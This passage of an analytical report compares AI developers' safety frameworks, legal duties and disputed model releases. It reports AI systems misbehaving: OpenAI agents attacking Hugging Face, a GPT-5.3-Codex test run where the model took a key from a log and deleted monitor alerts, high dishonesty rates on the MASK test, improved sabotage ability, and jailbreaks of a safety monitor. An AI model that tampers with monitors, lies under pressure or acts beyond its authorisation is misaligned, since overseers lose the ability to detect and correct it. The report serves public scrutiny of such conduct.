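Once a threshold was reached, the 2025 policy required Anthropic to have the required safeguards in place before going further, unless it used its exception for careless rivals. Under version 3.4, reaching a threshold mainly made the two rules about competitors relevant. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in the same month, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no rival was close, and it had no obvious way to show that every rival was safe. The company therefore probably had no duty to delay anything, but it chose to do so at the end of the month.

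So no one has identified anything that Claude's users lost in the rewrite, but outsiders lost a rule they could have held Anthropic to in November. It is uncertain how much protection that rule would have given, because Anthropic would first have had to decide what the missing safeguards were.

### Clauses about competitors elsewhere

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to keep developing it only if that risk was "high" or lower. The April 2025 version replaced these scores with the High and Critical levels. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and left it to OpenAI's other policies.

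The same version contains OpenAI's clause about rivals. Before making an adjustment under this clause, OpenAI must confirm that the risks in the world have actually changed and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

OpenAI's position is narrower than Anthropic's present one. OpenAI accepts a duty and describes when it may relax it, while Anthropic relies on its own discretion except in the circumstances where it says it has a duty. But OpenAI's condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because if a dangerous system is already available without safeguards, almost any company can argue that a second one adds little risk.

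Google DeepMind added a similar reservation to its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025. Whether it adopts the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, because the measures benefit society much less if only one company adopts them. In September 2025 it extended the framework to models that could manipulate people on a large scale. It also began requiring safety reviews before large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research, not only before public releases.

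Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, made an unusually plain promise to stop developing a model if it reached the "critical" level and not to release it if it reached the "high" level. But a model was critical only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, meaning one that people could not cause with tools they already had. Meta therefore needed no separate clause about competitors, because its model would no longer be unique once another company had released one with the same ability.

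All four companies tie their promises to what other developers do. Each can defend this, since one company that stops in a crowded field may prevent little harm. But together, the clauses let the least careful developer loosen the others' obligations. The promises, which several companies made to reassure the public, are therefore weakest when competition is most dangerous.

### The AI Safety Index

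The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, regularly ranks AI companies in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Axios reported the results under a headline about companies retreating from their safety pledges as AI became more capable.

Anthropic's rewrite fits that description. The index is useful because it applies the same questions to companies that describe their safeguards in different ways. But readers can't tell from a grade that combines dozens of indicators whether a company withdrew a promise, switched off a filter or published less than its rivals. With seven reviewers, one person's view can also noticeably affect a result.

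The index's closing date of 3 June excludes most of the events that would now matter. After that date, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and both OpenAI and Anthropic paused training following that summer's incidents. The index therefore neither penalizes the companies for those failures nor credits them for later withholding and delaying models.

The institute is also a participant in the debate. UA.News' *More than 80 experts warn investors ahead of Anthropic's IPO* reports that the institute's co-founder, the physicist Max Tegmark, signed a statement in November calling Anthropic reckless. He urged people to think twice before buying the company's shares. A poor grade from the institute is therefore weaker evidence than the same grade from a body with no position on whether companies should build such AI systems. This does not make the grades wrong, since the reviewers and their evidence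 can be judged separately, and people who worry about AI are likely to look closely at how companies handle it.

### Models that companies withheld or delayed

Companies have sometimes held models back when no published promise clearly required it. According to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*, Anthropic told investors that it had limited the release of Mythos because of the model's hacking abilities, and that this might have cost it revenue in the short term. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy is about cyberattacks. The company still offers Mythos, the version with looser safeguards, only to vetted customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that everyone else gets Fable, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

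OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company stopped the rollout on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capabilities against its unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI soon released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Before the release, it changed what the model refuses and narrowed access for cybersecurity customers. These changes address misuse. The monitors and network controls that OpenAI strengthened after the Hugging Face attack are more relevant to the unauthorised behaviour that had kept GPT-6.1 from the public.

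On 30 November Amodei announced Anthropic's delays in an essay he presented as the second part of his September call for a slower pace. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has moved the early training of its next model from November to January. During the delay, it is assigning technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and setting up new computing systems that should make the weights harder to steal. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future models.

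News reports differ on what exactly Anthropic stopped. Scripps News, carrying CNN's report, says the company has paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed training. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) mentions the training in its headline. Delaying training affects what Anthropic can build next year. A release pause would also limit what customers can buy now, though less than it might seem, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier.

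Amodei called the delays costly, and said the six weeks were a precaution rather than a response to a particular danger. The summer's pauses, by contrast, came after models had broken into other organisations' systems. Being precautionary also makes the six-week delay hard to check, because no published test result has to improve before training can begin. Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

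Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One day's trading is weak evidence, and shareholders may react differently to a six-month delay or to one that lets a rival overtake the company. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $518 billion on computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit, and it will have to pay much of that whether or not it has a new model to sell.

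The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, is meant to protect safety decisions from this kind of pressure. But NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) explains that all seven founders, together with a majority of the voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this power if they disagreed with the trust over whether to hold a model back for more tests. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion. The founders have not tried to dissolve the trust, and the November delays suggest that they are willing to give up some income for safety. However, the arrangement protects the public only as long as at least one founder supports it.

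These cases are evidence that companies don't always release models as soon as they can, but weaker evidence that they would stop for long. Anthropic's planned delay lasts about six weeks, and OpenAI was selling a successor within two months. In each case the company decided for itself when to stop, what to fix and when it had fixed enough.

### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, makes part of a voluntary practice mandatory. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main requirements cover those with annual revenue above $500 million. Those larger developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow the framework. The state's attorney general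 can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

But the company writes the framework itself and may change it. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer can therefore legally drop a promise to pause, as long as it explains why. The law does more to stop a company from quietly ignoring its rules than from weakening them. The maximum penalty is also tiny compared with the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised when it sold shares to the public.

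New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will likewise require the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, test their models, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice, which includes writing a safety framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way. Unlike the California law, the Act requires developers to reduce the risks whatever their own frameworks promise, although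 regulators still have to decide how much reduction is enough.

Anthropic sets out its legal obligations in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. It calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and directs readers to other documents where the law requires something different. The policy defines catastrophic risk as threats to human existence or to the basic stability of the world, while the framework uses California's definition, which also covers much smaller disasters.

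Anthropic has practical reasons to keep its voluntary targets separate from its legal obligations. The law covers matters that Anthropic does not consider its most important risks. A company that could be fined for missing any target would also probably set easier ones, and the Roadmap goals are meant to be difficult. OpenAI keeps two documents as well.

The objection is that the document the public knows is not the one the state enforces. Anthropic's reputation rests largely on the Responsible Scaling Policy, but if only the compliance framework counts as its framework under Senate Bill 53, the company could break a promise in that policy without breaking that part of the law. The ban on misleading statements might still apply, and so might securities law, now that Anthropic has described its policy to investors. No court has yet ruled on how far either would reach. For now, anyone who wants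 to know whether Anthropic is legally bound to hold back a model has to look in the compliance framework, since the two rules about competitors in version 3.4 are voluntary.

In his November essay, Amodei called for the law to go further, with mandatory testing by government agencies or independent organisations and risk assessments that also cover models used only inside the companies. The self-policing agreement that Anthropic and several competitors signed with President Trump in September requires neither. Mandatory outside testing would mean that developers no longer decide alone whether a model has crossed a threshold. It would also apply equally to the rivals whose behaviour Anthropic gave as its reason for withdrawing the original promise.

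## Releases and products in which safeguards were reportedly skipped or loosened

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether they have followed their safety frameworks, so accusations that they skipped a safeguard usually come from campaign groups, journalists or people suing them. The developers' own documents can settle some of these accusations, because they often contain both the rule and an account of what the developer did.

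### GPT-5.3-Codex and safeguards against misalignment

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with this rating needs strong security, safeguards against misuse before public release, and safeguards against misalignment if the company uses it internally on a large scale. The dispute over this release is about the misalignment safeguards.

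OpenAI did add safeguards against misuse. Fortune (2026) reported that the company held back full API access at first and set up a trusted-access programme for security professionals. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, a monitor also checked conversations for dangerous hacking requests. Testers who spent 1,375 hours attacking the monitor found six universal jailbreaks, and Britain's AI Security Institute found another in about ten hours. OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that it could still detect and ban people who got past the monitor.

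OpenAI had less to report on safeguards against misalignment. It had been monitoring its own staff's use of such models for five months, but only by reading the records afterwards. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledges that this could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a Safeguards Report, which must show that its safeguards are sufficient. It argues that the framework did not require misalignment safeguards for this model. In a note in the card, it calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and says it meant to require them only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

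The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore violating California's Senate Bill 53. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

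The framework's text mostly favours the critics. Its list of safeguards for a High cyber rating includes misalignment safeguards and doesn't mention autonomy. But the words "in conjunction with" appear in the next column, where OpenAI describes the danger that an autonomous model could get past its sandboxes and monitors. OpenAI can argue that the misalignment safeguards were meant for that danger and are unnecessary without it. At least one outside reader was unsure before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an earlier commentary, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating but added "probably".

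Another part of the framework makes OpenAI's reading harder to accept. It lists a model's inability to act autonomously as one argument the company can use in a Safeguards Report to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. OpenAI would then have to demonstrate a lack of autonomy in the report, rather than cite it as a reason not to write one.

This would have been difficult to demonstrate, because OpenAI admits that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement. The evidence in the system card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80 per cent of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, up from 53 per cent for its predecessor, and OpenAI thought the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". American government testers saw the model make progress on hard problems after tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges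 in an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. The framework's definition of long-range autonomy is also demanding, since it requires enough autonomy to carry out something like a serious cyberattack with no human directing it.

One of the simulated attacks shows why such safeguards are useful. The model set off so many alarms that the exercise stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log, used it to get into the alarm system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. Its job was to hack, so this is not evidence of misalignment, but a misaligned model with the same skill could tamper with a real monitor. Apollo Research tested the model for deception and found little, but it also found that the model was considerably better at sabotage than earlier models.

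OpenAI released the model without misalignment safeguards it considered adequate for a Safeguards Report, and it explained its narrower reading of the rule only in the document that accompanied the release. It is disputed whether OpenAI broke the framework. It is also alleged to have broken the law, and California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The dispute revived in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, who argued that models able to work alone for days clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. The agents in July were running newer models, so the attack does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had this autonomy in February. But it weakens OpenAI's case for waiting, because five months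 after deciding that a High model did not need the safeguards, the company was running models that needed them even by its own interpretation of the requirement, and their written reasoning went unmonitored during the hacking tests.

Several critics went further and told Nolan that the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had worked out what safeguards that level requires. OpenAI did not answer the question directly but said it would publish a technical report. A model can qualify as Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, and Johnston himself was unsure whether the flaws in this attack were serious enough. A model can also qualify by inventing and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. That seems closer to what happened,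 though one could dispute how new the attack was.

### Google's updated Deep Think

On 12 February 2026 Google released a new version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini models spend longer on hard problems. It scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google published no new safety evaluation with the release.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework calls for an evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's findings. A puzzle-solving score that nearly triples is hard to describe as anything but a material increase, even though puzzle-solving is not a dangerous ability.

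A Google spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluation of that model applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after Deep Think. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, describes Deep Think as built on 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that people had been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. The inference is plausible because it would explain the jump in scores, but Google can update the page at any time, so it doesn't prove which model was running on 12 February.

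Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation focused on Deep Think. The model did not reach any of the capability thresholds that Google calls critical capability levels. In biology and chemistry, it gave accurate and usable information but left out too much at critical stages to help an attacker significantly. It was better at cyberattacks than Gemini 3 Pro, and both models passed the lower "alert threshold" that leads to extra tests. When Google accounted for the cost of computing, the model was considerably worse at cyberattacks with Deep Think than without it.

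Some other results had changed enough to show why the old evaluation was a poor substitute. On a set of AI research tasks, the average score rose from 1.04 to 1.27, where 1 is a human baseline. In one task, the model cut the running time of a training program from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. It also almost always passed three tests of how well a model understands its own situation, which no earlier model had passed consistently.

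The model card does not give the dates of these tests, so Google may have run them before or after it released the model on 12 February. If it ran them before, it followed the rule about testing and was merely slow to publish. Google's second answer supports this possibility, but its first answer was wrong about what it had released, if Gallagher is right about the model. The good results make it unlikely that the delay put anyone in danger, but they could have justified the release only if Google already had them.

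### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI's case needs much less interpretation. In its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) made it a condition of release that a model's dishonesty rate on a test called MASK stay below one in two. MASK asks a model a question neutrally, then asks again in a situation that puts pressure on it to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure.

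Six days later, *xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card (2025)* reported a rate of 71.9 per cent for a new programming model. The company had already tested the final version, so it knew the result when it released the model.

xAI gave a reason. It expected people to use the model for programming rather than as a general assistant, so it did not consider the result a serious concern. It thought its safety training might be partly responsible, because that training teaches the model to answer every request that does not clearly show a wish to do something forbidden. But the framework contains no exception for programming models. The model card also mentions that customers could use the model for general chat, which was xAI's own reason for giving it most of the same tests as its main model, Grok 4.

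Gallagher argues that dishonesty is more dangerous in an agent that writes and runs code than in a chatbot. An agent that lies about whether its program passed the tests can do damage. But MASK measures lies in conversation, and xAI ran it without the software that turns the model into an agent, so the score is weak evidence of how often the model would lie about its code, and even weaker evidence of whether it would try to escape human control. A limit that allows a model to lie almost half the time offers little protection against catastrophe, so the breach is better evidence of how xAI treats its own rules than of how dangerous the model was.

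The model also had refusal training and input filters for biological and chemical weapons. It refused every request in xAI's main test of serious crimes, even when testers used jailbreaks. In one test of the model as an agent, however, it carried out 17 per cent of harmful tasks.

Later models came close to the limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives that model a dishonesty rate of 47 per cent when it reasons before answering and 63 per cent when it does not, so it met the condition only when it reasoned first. Gallagher reports 49 per cent for Grok 4.1 Thinking.

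xAI's newer framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026, still mentions tests for deception in its section on loss of control, but that section sets no numerical limit (xAI, 2026). xAI now promises to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable after considering all the evidence. This rule lets xAI consider more than one crude test, but outsiders would find it nearly impossible to catch the company breaking it. Under the earlier limit, anyone could compare a result of 71.9 with the maximum of 50.

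xAI had also been late to publish anything at all. Fortune (2025) reported in July 2025 that the company had released Grok 4 without a public safety report, although it had agreed at the Seoul summit to be open about its models' abilities and risks. xAI did not reply when Fortune asked whether a report existed. The framework that xAI broke in August was itself overdue. It replaced a draft that, according to Dataconomy (2025), applied only to future models "not currently in development".

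### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some of its newest models for dangerous abilities, whereas testers had previously had months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some dangers became apparent only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

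OpenAI released the new version of the Preparedness Framework a few days later. In it, the company writes that it can now improve and release models more often, so it needs tests that can keep up. Every covered model goes through automated tests. If the results stay below a level OpenAI set in advance, its internal safety committee can decide that no further work is necessary. The committee can also ask for a "deep dive", which may include attacks by human experts or a laboratory study.

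OpenAI's own policy confirms its move towards faster, automated testing. The claims about how little time testers had for particular models come from people the newspaper did not name. The framework sets no minimum testing time, so a short test does not violate it.

A shorter test isn't always worse. A program can try thousands of known attacks overnight, more than a group of people could try in a month. But it is less likely to discover a new kind of attack, and it cannot replace a study in which novices try to do laboratory work with a model's help. Whether anyone does this slower work often depends on the results of the automated tests. If those tests miss a new ability, the committee may see no reason to look for it.

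### ChatGPT's rules on self-harm

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In October, they amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules on self-harm.

According to the parents' complaint, OpenAI's earlier rules required the model to refuse to discuss suicide and self-harm. The parents claim that in May 2024 OpenAI instead told the model to keep the conversation going and give the user room to talk. In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of forbidden content and told the model to take care in risky situations. The parents say OpenAI did this to keep people using the product.

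OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It said ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its protections, and that he had broken its terms of use, which barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent. It also said the complaint quoted his conversations selectively. The parents' lawyer objected that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using the product as it was designed to work.

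OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave, so outsiders can check the change in wording, but it is harder to say whether the change loosened the safeguards. A flat refusal may leave a person in distress with nobody to talk to, so a company could have good reason to prefer a model that lets the person talk and suggests where to find help. But such a model needs to detect when a conversation is becoming dangerous, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Neither the complaint nor OpenAI's answer is a finding of fact, so the company's motive and whether different rules would have saved Adam are for the court to decide.

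After the lawsuit, OpenAI added protections, including parental controls in September 2025. These changes don't prove that the earlier rules caused the death, since companies often improve a product after an accident regardless of who was to blame.

### Grok's sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025, large numbers of users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or with fewer clothes. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. Some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days.

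xAI's terms already forbade pornographic images of real people and any sexualisation of children. The rule therefore existed, but the product did not reliably enforce it. The problem was not entirely new either, since Dataconomy had noted in May 2025 that Grok would undress photos of women when asked. That makes it more likely that an effective filter had never covered these requests than that xAI switched one off in December, though only the company could say for certain.

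xAI's owner, Elon Musk, said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. The company first limited image generation on X to paying customers on 9 January 2026. This made users easier to identify but still let them buy access to the same tool. On 14 January X announced that it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing for everyone, including subscribers. Authorities in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations.

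The new restrictions did not fully work. When Reuters reporters tested Grok after the announcement, it still often produced sexualised pictures from their photographs, even when they said that the person had not consented. Their test was small and did not measure how many such pictures people were still making. The number of public images may well have fallen sharply, even though a determined user could still get one.

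Unlike the disputes over safety frameworks, this case involved sexualised pictures of real women, a harm people could recognise without a specialist or a capability threshold. xAI announced its broader restrictions about two weeks after the pictures began to spread widely. It had left a much less visible problem, the 71.9 per cent dishonesty rate, in a released model.

### Military work and the Pentagon's demand

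A company can also loosen a safeguard by permitting a use it once banned. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its rules but kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons or hurt people. It said that it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work, such as protecting software from attack, fitted its mission. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

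The published texts show both changes, which withdrew promises about customers but did not switch off a filter. Whether they made anything less safe depends on how the armed forces then used the models, which outsiders can rarely find out.

Anthropic had allowed the military to use its model Claude, except for mass surveillance of Americans and in weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses. Defence officials said they did not want to do either of these things, but that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on military operations.

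Amodei refused on 26 February. He argued that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that AI could assemble scattered, harmless-looking data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that existing law did not foresee this. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon and said the agreement contained similar limits. Critics doubted this because the agreement also permitted use for all lawful purposes.

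Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate supply-chain order, made under another law, while it considered the case. Both rulings were interim, so neither settled whether the government could punish a company for keeping such limits.

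Anthropic's record is mixed. It withdrew most of its promise to pause, then two days later refused the Pentagon and kept two limits at the risk of losing its government business. The limits were in one respect easier to keep than the promise, because Anthropic knew exactly what they required.

### Anthropic's usage policy of October 2026

Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its rules for ordinary customers. Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026) describes the company's annual update in October, shortly before the American midterm elections. The update added a ban on such behavior towards Anthropic's models. The ban applies only in extreme cases, so customers may still get frustrated with Claude or write dark fiction.

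The section on elections now focuses on lies about candidates or how to vote, impersonation of candidates and officials, and attempts to keep people from voting. Anthropic also removed a complete ban on using Claude to target voters with personalised messages. The ban could apparently have blocked harmless work, such as translating a voter guide or explaining how to correct a mistake on a postal ballot.

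That explanation is reasonable, because a rule against all personalised messages would block officials who help people vote as well as campaigns that manipulate them. But a campaign may now be able to use Claude to write a different message for each kind of voter, as long as the messages do not lie, impersonate anyone or discourage people from voting. Truthful messages can still manipulate people, for instance by telling each voter only about the policy most likely to frighten them. The new rule is narrower and probably easier to enforce, but it gives less protection.

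The change in wording does not reveal whether Anthropic also adjusted the classifiers and monitoring it uses to enforce the policy.
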